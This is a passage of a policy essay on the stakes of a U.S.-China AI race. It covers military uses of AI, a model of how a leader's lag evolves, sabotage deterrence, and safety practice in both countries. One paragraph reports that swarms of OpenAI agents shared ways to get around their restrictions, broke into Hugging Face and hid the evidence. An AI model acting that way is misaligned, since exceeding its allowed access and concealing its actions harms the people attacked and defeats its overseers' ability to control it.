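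Some of the records name commercial models. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. The state-owned arms company Norinco had already unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found further notices. In October 2024, the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. In July, it sought DeepSeek at a cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."

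These records are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but not of what it can do. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not find out whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives.

The notices also suggest that the PLA doesn't need the world's best model for every job. It asked for DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen although American models were better. It can run the Chinese models on closed networks without relying on a foreign supplier.

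The PLA also benefits from American models indirectly. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, described in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can copy the public models underneath Pentagon systems without breaking into the Pentagon. If Elbaum is right, the American military gets less from its country's lead in public models than the test scores suggest, and would lose less if that lead disappeared.

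Chinese experts have described serious obstacles to their military's use of AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about data, sensors, networks that an enemy could attack, and whether AI systems were reliable enough to trust. The articles predate today's agents, which may have solved some of these problems but can't supply missing sensors. The PLA also has little combat data of its own because it last fought a major war in 1979.

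### Drones and factories

Amodei used drones as his example, but the best general models, such as K3, which runs on 64 chips, are too big to fit in one. A drone needs small, fast software that keeps working after the enemy jams its radio. A frontier model could help engineers write that software or plan a swarm's mission before takeoff. Still, an eight-month lead in frontier models would not automatically bring an equal lead in drones.

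Anthropic's estimate of weeks is plausible for drones that already exist and can accept new software, but getting the drones takes much longer. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the American military must overcome to transform itself with AI.

Bauschard broadens this objection, pointing out that somebody has to find the minerals, make the components, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished drones to the war. He is right, but this is not very reassuring for the United States, because China has the larger industrial base. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the American arsenal is so depleted that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It calls for the United States to build "precise mass," or large numbers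 of accurate weapons.

Large numbers are difficult to overcome with quality. In a simple model of combat published by the engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1916, the strength of a force that uses aimed fire is

strength = effectiveness × number²

If China has twice as many drones, each American drone must be four times as effective to make the two sides equal. The numerical advantage is squared because a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. This formula fits drones that fight each other better than drones that crash into fixed targets, which would need to be only about twice as effective.

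China could thus win a drone war with somewhat worse AI. If the United States lost its lead in AI, it would lose a possible way to make up for its smaller numbers, but it is not clear that the present lead gives it a fourfold advantage, or even a twofold one.

### Intelligence and planning in the Iran war

The best recent evidence on intelligence and planning comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

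Those numbers are high, but they don't measure how much AI contributed. It would help to know how many targets the same aircraft could have struck without it. After the first day, the pace fell to about 400 targets a day, perhaps because planners had prepared the opening list long in advance. Maven also does far more than run a generative model, so its record is only weak evidence of what a better model would add.

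The strikes did not bring victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

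Maven was also involved in a mistaken American strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, on the first day of the war. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to an intelligence record that the military had not properly updated after the site changed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review also blames reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. AI's exact role remains unsettled. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

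Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has little time to check. A faster system using the same outdated record would only have produced the mistake sooner. A better model might have detected that newer satellite images didn't match the record, but only if someone had given it the images and set it to compare them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

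Iran may be a poor guide to a war over Taiwan. The United States was much stronger than Iran before it used any AI, and bombing may never have been able to achieve American aims. Around Taiwan, each side would be trying to find and sink the other's ships within days, and a military that found them hours earlier might destroy much of the other's force before it could respond. China would only have to keep the American navy away for long enough, not defeat the United States everywhere. Faster planning would therefore be more valuable against China than it was against Iran. Accurate data would also be more important, because an enemy navy would be moving, hiding and setting out decoys.

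### Weapons research

Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which would turn a lead in AI into a lead in many military technologies. The cryptographic discoveries are strong evidence that AI can already do research of military value, although they are mathematical and didn't require a test site or a production line.

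Most weapons need physical testing and production as well as design. Suppose a new missile takes three years to design and seven to test and produce. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the program takes 7.3 years instead of ten, which is usefully shorter but only by about a quarter. Weapons won't arrive at anything like the pace Aschenbrenner imagines unless AI speeds up the physical work too. He expects robots to do that work, but they still fail at most real-world tasks.

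Nevertheless, a long lead could be most dangerous in weapons research. A country that fully automated research and production well before its rival might develop several new weapons before the rival could copy the first.

### Money and organization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much a military has to reorganize to use it. Cheap innovations that need little reorganization spread quickly, so the inventor's advantage is brief. Expensive ones favor rich countries. Those that require a lot of reorganization favor militaries that are willing to change, which may not include the inventor's. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but its admirals saw aircraft mainly as support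 for battleships. The American and Japanese navies did more to organize their fleets around carriers and gained more from them.

The theory is a military counterpart to Ding's argument about the economy, and its predictions differ by how AI is used. A government with skilled hackers can give them a better model without reorganizing much, so the country with the best model should benefit quickly but not for long. A planning system like Maven requires more change, because the services have to share their data and officers have to decide which judgments to leave to a machine. The PLA's official newspaper has insisted for years that AI can't replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) thinks the PLA may no longer be able to keep that promise.

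The American military has organizational problems of its own, which limit the benefit of having the world's best models at home. It has wavered on whether its suppliers may use them. In July 2026, the Air Force told several of the biggest defense contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. The Pentagon reversed the order about a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026).

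Agentic AI might weaken Horowitz's theory. Navies had to train crews to operate aircraft carriers, but agents may be able to do much of the staff work that a military would otherwise need years to learn. Commanders would still have to give the agents access to secret data and the authority to act on it. A cautious military could take years to do that even with an excellent model, while a reckless one could do it in weeks and risk disaster.

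In a rival view, organization hardly matters. Clancy and Naugle assume in their model that a nation's power in agentic AI depends on its total compute. They acknowledge that their starting assumptions are debatable, and the Iran war is a reason for doubt. If they were right, though, the United States would remain stronger than China even with a slightly worse AI model, because it has so much more compute.

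### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to China turning an AI lead into military domination. Even if China had much better AI, the United States could still destroy Chinese cities with missiles launched from submarines. To escape that threat, China would have to sink nearly all the submarines at sea or intercept nearly all their missiles.

Suppose eight American submarines are on patrol and China has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, China has about a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of sinking all eight. At least one submarine survives 57 percent of the time, and a single submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so Chinese leaders would still be taking a terrible risk. The danger to the United States is greater if one breakthrough in detection exposes every submarine at once, because the chances are then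 no longer independent. That possibility is a good reason to take the PLA's work on tracking submarines seriously, although its goal is long-term and the United States could use AI to make its submarines harder to find.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal to apply deterrence to AI itself, in which each country would refrain from seeking dominance because the other could attack its AI infrastructure.

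Nuclear deterrence has limits, because an American president is very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a hacked port or stolen messages, and might not start one over Taiwan. A Chinese lead could therefore cost the United States secrets, the use of some infrastructure in a crisis, and perhaps the ability to defend Taiwan. These would be severe losses, but China could not dictate terms to the United States itself while enough American missiles could still reach China.

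## Whether a lost lead could be regained

How much a Chinese lead would harm the United States depends largely on how long it lasted. If it lasted only a year, American developers could then win back many of their customers, and software companies could fix the flaws that Chinese hackers had been using. A permanent lead would be far worse, and some of the strongest warnings assume that any Chinese lead would be permanent.

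### The claim that the leader stays ahead

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he had gone further, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The columnist Marc Thiessen has reported a similar argument from Chris Brose, an executive at the American company Anduril, that the United States might be unable to regain a lead once it lost one. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons to the Pentagon, so it would profit if the government accepted his argument.

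Bessent's remark makes little sense if the United States could regain the lead. During a year in second place, the country would still have its nuclear weapons, its allies and most of its economy, and all of them would still matter. People who believe the lead would be permanent are usually thinking of AI that improves AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AI systems might help with the research and engineering that produce the next systems, which would then be better at the same work, and so on, until progress became extremely fast. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

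Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington has concluded that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win a permanent strategic advantage. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Graylin thinks key parts of this view need closer examination.

Even if self-improving AI let the leader pull far ahead, the follower could quite possibly reach the same point a few months later. The story also includes the separate claim that the follower would never get there.

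### A model of the lag

Suppose that the speed at which a country's AI improves depends only on how good its AI already is. If *A* is the country's capability on some scale, then

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

where *f* is the same for both countries and is always positive. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader, at the same speed, but later. If it is *L* months behind at the start,

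follower's capability at month *t* = leader's capability at month *t* − *L*

and it will always be *L* months behind. This is true for any *f*, including one that produces an intelligence explosion.

If capability doubles every six months and the follower is six months behind, the leader is at 200 when the follower is at 100. A year later, they are at 800 and 400. The gap has grown from 100 points to 400, but the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader.

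Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader needs six months to go from 100 to 200, then three months to reach 400, six weeks to reach 800 and about three weeks to reach 1,600. At this rate its capability would become infinite at month 12, which is impossible, so suppose also that a shortage of chips or electricity stops progress at 1,600.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
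|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 2 times |
| 9 | 400 | 141 | 2.8 times |
| 10.5 | 800 | 168 | 4.8 times |
| 11.25 | 1,600 | 183 | 8.7 times |
| 12 | 1,600 | 200 | 8 times |
| 15 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 times |
| 17.25 | 1,600 | 1,600 | None |

The follower appears too far behind to catch up in month 11, but it has caught up completely by month 17. All of these numbers are invented. The limit at 1,600 lets the follower draw level, but the lag is six months with or without that limit.

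So an intelligence explosion would make a lead larger without making it last longer. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to stop the follower, such as by wrecking its data centers or taking control of its chip supply. Self-improving AI might make that easier, and an eightfold advantage could be enough. But stopping the follower would be a separate step, and it would face the same obstacles as military domination, including the American submarines.

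### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

Real countries don't improve at the same rate for a given level of AI, because they have different amounts of compute. Suppose that China leads by six months but the United States, with more chips, covers the same ground 25 percent faster. Progress that takes China *t* months then takes the United States 0.8*t*, and it catches up when

6 + 0.8*t* = *t*

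which gives *t* = 30 months. Under these assumptions the United States would regain a lost lead in two and a half years.

An intelligence explosion might not give the United States that much time. If China takes the leader's role in the table and the United States again moves 25 percent faster, China goes from 200 to 1,600 in 5.25 months and the United States does so in 4.2. By the time China reaches the limit, the United States has cut the lag only from six months to about five. The best version of the argument that a lost lead would be permanent is that, when progress is very fast, a follower with more compute runs out of time to use it.

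The leader could also slow the follower down, as the United States already does with its export controls. China could hold back materials that American industry needs, and in the June speech Bessent threatened retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains." A Chinese blockade of Taiwan is the greater danger. As Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there, so a blockade could destroy the compute advantage the United States would need to catch up.

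The follower can also distill the leader's models, read its papers, download any weights it publishes, hire its staff or steal its technology. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A thief who copied a model's weights would immediately reach the leader's level, however long the lag had been. Smuggling chips narrows the difference in compute. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* describes a House hearing at which the chairman, John Moolenaar, cited a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case, which is more than SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had spent on all its servers when R1 came out.

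If Chhabra is right that the American lead would be about 18 months without distillation, Chinese developers have cut that lead by about half or more through copying. Copying can bring them close to the American frontier but not past it. To move ahead, they would have to improve faster on their own, and once ahead they would have no better models to copy.

The United States would then be copying Chinese models, and how well it could do so would depend on whether Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. They have a strong reason to publish while they are behind, because free models win users from better ones. A company with the best model could charge for it, and Beijing might forbid the company to publish the weights. American developers would then have to learn what they could from a paid service, as Chinese developers do now, or through espionage.

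### How the lag has moved

The history since 2022 is mildly encouraging for a country that falls behind. Estimates of China's lag have fallen from three years or more to between four and eight months. Because the early figure was a guess and the later ones are measurements, the lag may have shrunk less than they suggest. Still, China went from well behind to within months of the frontier with much less compute than the United States.

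The gap in ability has not shrunk in the same way, because American frontier models now improve more than twice as fast on Epoch AI's index as they did before reasoning models arrived. In the model, too, faster progress makes the same lag look worse. This also explains how people can disagree about whether China is catching up. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford researchers who wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead." That conclusion fits scores on tests the best models have nearly mastered better than it fits scores on the hardest tests.

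If compute alone determined how fast a country improved, America's advantage of about ten to one should have made China's lag grow every year, by three months at the hypothetical 25 percent difference in speed. It didn't, so either extra compute adds less speed than that or copying has made up for it. The November reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, after tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation, suggest that copying had helped China a good deal.

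None of this evidence shows that a country can retake the lead, because the lead has not passed from one country to another. The evidence also comes from years when people, rather than AI systems, did nearly all AI research.

### How much AI research AI can do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to customers.

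These success rates give only a rough idea of how much agents speed up research. If a project consisted entirely of such tasks, and agents did their share instantly with no need for checking, people would still have to do the other 54 percent, so the project would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). The same calculation for March gives 1.3. The real gain could be lower, since researchers have to check the agents' work, do longer tasks themselves and wait for experiments to run. It could also be higher if agents try ideas that nobody would have had time for. OpenAI's figures describe tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which are probably the ones they expected agents to do well.

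Still, the rate doubled in seven months. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, their agents may now do AI research roughly as well as OpenAI's did in the spring. That matches the model, in which each country gets the same help at the same stage and the follower gets it later.

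The cost of using AI agents for research favors the United States. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A laboratory that is short of chips can't give its researchers that much, even if its agents are just as good. As agents take over more of the research, a country's supply of chips becomes more important relative to its number of researchers.

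In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to be less confident about chips. He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. Chips are hard to copy, but an algorithm may fit in a few pages, and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. A lead based on algorithms is therefore easier to lose, and to regain, than one based on hardware.

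Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A country with plenty of compute should make more of the discoveries, but others can still use them once they leak. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model eight months after its release would cost about 40 percent as much as the original (4^(−8/12) ≈ 0.4). The lower cost would also help the United States if it fell behind.

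The timing of automated research determines how much damage a short lead could do. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

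Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for forecasting such a large change. OpenAI's target is somewhat later. But even a one-in-three chance that research speeds up this much in 2027 would matter, because a six-month lead that year would then give a country a far bigger advantage than the same lead has given the United States so far.

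Even then, as with new weapons, a follower that lost the race to invent something might still have years before the leader could deploy it.

### Why belief in permanence is dangerous

A country can put up with being six months behind for a while, but one that expects its rival's lead to become permanent has a reason to act before it does. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. One possible answer is that Beijing would attack while it still could.

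A simple calculation shows why the belief matters so much. Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the American lead is about to become permanent, and *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *D* be the harm to China from permanent American dominance and *W* the harm from the war that an attack would start. An attack looks worthwhile to Beijing if

*p* × *q* × *D* > *W*

Suppose that *D* is 100, *W* is 40 and *q* is one half. If Chinese leaders put the chance of permanence at 10 percent, the left side is 5 and they hold back. If they put it at 90 percent, the left side is 45 and they attack, even though neither country's AI has changed. The same calculation applies to an American president who believes a Chinese lead would be permanent and has heard from the Treasury secretary that nothing else would matter.

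Leaders who think nuclear war is at least as bad as being dominated will not start one, however high *p* is. Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt the warning. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as a computer program.

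But they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge the balance and expect to win.

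A conflict over Taiwan is more plausible than a sudden attack on American data centers. It could begin for reasons that predate the AI race, and fear of falling behind in AI would only have to make Beijing less willing to wait.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is more tempting than war because it is less expensive. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base a proposal on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then strike data centers if those failed. Knowing this should deter every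 country from making such a bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the threat more stable, for example by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of attack and by building data centers away from cities. If the proposal worked, the United States could tolerate a Chinese lead of some months, because it could stop China from making the lead permanent.

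The threat has to be believable, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers could start the war the proposal is meant to prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal with *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

Sabotage also may not achieve much. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by three months, it is still ahead. Its researchers would keep their knowledge, and they can store copies of their models elsewhere. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly against a country that now expected attacks and might well strike back.

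Deciding what should set off an attack is also hard. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a data center running an intelligence explosion may look just like one answering customers' questions. No particular success rate on research tasks marks when a rival should feel threatened. A country may therefore attack an ordinary product on suspicion, or wait for proof until it is too late.

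Accidents are a related problem. Training runs fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the two governments have set up a dialogue that includes communication about serious incidents and exchanges on how to test advanced models. This is a small step that could help, since a quick call about a failed training run is useful even between rivals. The dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow down, and Bessent said in the same speech that their interests "will not always coincide."

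The sabotage proposal is quite convincing as an account of what frightened governments might do. It is much weaker as a plan for keeping the peace, because nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has and what would provoke it.

### Preparing for second place

In June 2025, two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should prepare for the possibility of losing the AI competition. According to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025), they thought American companies were ahead, but that advances by DeepSeek and Huawei showed the gap was narrowing fast. Among other things, they wanted Washington to make American models more open and more attractive.

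If the United States fell behind, its companies could win many users by giving away good open models, as Chinese companies have done from second place. While the United States still leads, however, every set of weights it publishes helps Chinese developers catch up, so releasing open models as insurance against losing the lead could also make that loss more likely. Publishing models somewhat below the frontier, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, avoids most of this problem. But such models might not keep users for long, given how quickly developers abandoned Meta's Llama.

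Wider use of AI at home has no such drawback. On *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from July 2026, Sebastian Mallaby argued that the race may depend more on which country adopts AI across its economy than on who builds the smartest model first. American hospitals and factories that had reorganized around AI could switch to a better model even if it came from China or arrived six months late.

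Some further precautions follow from the lag model. A country that expects to catch up needs the compute to move faster than the leader, so it would want to make more of its advanced chips outside Taiwan. It would also want to limit what the leader could do in the meantime, by fixing old software, replacing weak cryptography and keeping its own submarines hidden. All of this would be worth doing even if China never took the lead, and most of it takes years, so the United States would have to start while it was still ahead.

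## Influence over AI rules and safety

A country that leads in AI may also get more say over how everyone uses it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to assume this during the Beijing summit of May 2026. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models "and then roll those out to the world," as reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He also doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. If he is right, the United States would lose influence over surveillance, weapons and safety testing by falling behind China.

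### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published on the day of Bessent's interview, makes a fuller version of this argument. It describes two possible futures. In the good one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington can use its advantage to press Beijing on trade and AI governance.

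In the paper's bad scenario, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China has built them into its economy and security services faster. Many poorer countries rely on Huawei and Alibaba data centers, which gives Beijing influence over them. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic goes further, saying that Chinese companies might overtake American ones and that authoritarian governments would then shape the rules for AI.

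Chinese models are already only a few months behind American ones. The bad scenario is therefore close to the present in terms of capability, and it is bad because China does better at adoption and sales. The good scenario requires an American lead roughly two to four times as long as today's.

To get from a lead in models to control over rules and repression, several things have to be true:

- The country with the best models decides how developers build, test and release them.
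- Other countries accept its rules along with its technology.
- Better AI lets an authoritarian government repress its own people with fewer police and censors.
- That government sells the same tools to other autocrats.

### How rules spread

Companies often follow the rules of the places where they want to sell, wherever the technology comes from. The European Union is well behind the United States and China in AI, and was behind in internet services when its data-protection law took effect in 2018. American companies complied anyway, and some applied parts of the law to customers elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. It depends on a large, rich market, which the United States would still have if it fell behind in AI.

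Europe's influence has limits, though. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that the EU has delayed its AI law's requirements for high-risk uses by 16 months, although the law's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. Governments that worry about missing out on a technology may regulate its makers less strictly.

Leaders in AI have more influence over technical standards. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data, and its competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. If the best agents were Chinese, developers everywhere might build around a Chinese protocol instead. That would give Chinese companies some advantage, but a standard for connecting models to tools doesn't determine whether police may use those models to track dissidents.

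The United States was ahead in AI in 2026 but mostly declined to write rules for it, which fits poorly with the claim that the leader writes the rules. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

China has been much more active in AI governance, despite being second in AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and, from July 2025, an action plan and a proposal for a new international body. China launched that body as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, the same month that Xi Jinping called for openness in AI. It has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that China presented it to developing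 countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology," which Roytburg takes as an indirect criticism of American chip controls.

Membership doesn't prove much influence, since a country can join and still buy American models. But being behind may have helped China recruit members, because a country in second place gains by sharing technology and calling for openness, while the leader has more to withhold. These proposals are therefore a poor guide to what China would want if it led, since it might then quickly lose interest in openness.

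### Surveillance and repression

Anthropic's strongest point about repression is that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse in a way that AI can't. AI can also read far more than people can. Its example is Xinjiang, where the authorities have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

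But China built that system without leading in generative AI, and it doesn't need the lead to build a worse one. If the government had a model read 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,000 words, for each of China's 1.4 billion people, the total would be 14 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter, a single marketplace, was handling about 30 trillion a day in November 2026, much of it for Chinese models. A cheap model several months behind the frontier would probably be good enough to flag suspicious messages. Tighter chip controls would make such a system more expensive but probably wouldn't prevent it.

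China also exported surveillance technology widely without leading in AI. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted Chinese suppliers of AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American suppliers in 32, years before Chinese language models came close to American ones. Buyers wanted working cameras and software at a good price, often with a Chinese loan.

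A Chinese lead could still make matters worse, because some governments that now use American models under terms forbidding certain kinds of surveillance might switch to better Chinese models without those terms. But American companies that refuse such customers already leave the sales to Chinese competitors. The United States would probably lose less here than Anthropic suggests, because it has little power to prevent this kind of repression now.

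### Safety practice in the two countries

Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Its paper says that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It adds that an independent assessment from April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

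The count is at least a year old, and some Chinese practice has changed since. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, which is the kind of precaution American companies take. The delay was short, given that weights cannot be withdrawn once released. The count also measures what companies publish, which may be less than what they test.

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Z.ai signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that December. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, so signing them does not guarantee that a company will test its models or publish the results.

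Chinese law is stricter than American federal law in that, since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet government requirements, including security assessments and registration for many services. Much of what these requirements cover is political content, so a model can meet them and still help someone make a weapon. In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls the process voluntary and incomplete. It also argues that in both countries, the officials who know most about testing models often lack the authority to act on the results.

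American companies' testing has not prevented security incidents. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, describes two involving OpenAI's agents. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of them took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, exchanging ways to get around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face and hid the evidence. Khalid notes that no Chinese model or laboratory was involved in either incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help in fighting off the attack, so the team used an open Chinese model.

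We know about these incidents partly because American companies and their victims disclosed them, and a Chinese laboratory might not have done so. More capable agents can also do more damage. The incidents therefore don't show that Chinese laboratories are safer, but they do show that American leadership in AI doesn't guarantee safety.

### Does a lead buy caution?

Anthropic thinks a close race makes everyone less careful. Companies on both sides hurry their releases and skip tests, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a bigger lead, American companies could slow down and still stay ahead, and Washington could bargain with Beijing over safety from a stronger position.

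In September, Amodei proposed that American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China, since a longer delay would put them behind. If they are six months ahead and pause for three months while Chinese companies carry on, they keep a three-month lead. A nine-month pause would put them three months behind.

He added details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his September call, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect the companies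 they are supposed to restrain.

One wait of that length fits within a lead of four to eight months. But companies would have to wait again at every big step, and two to four waits would use up the lead if nothing restored it in between. The lead might last longer in practice, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy during a pause. Amodei's plan therefore works best with a longer lead, which Anthropic's chip policies are meant to produce.

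A simple model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), helps explain why both sides of this argument sound reasonable. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much caution to take. Caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest value of

skill − caution

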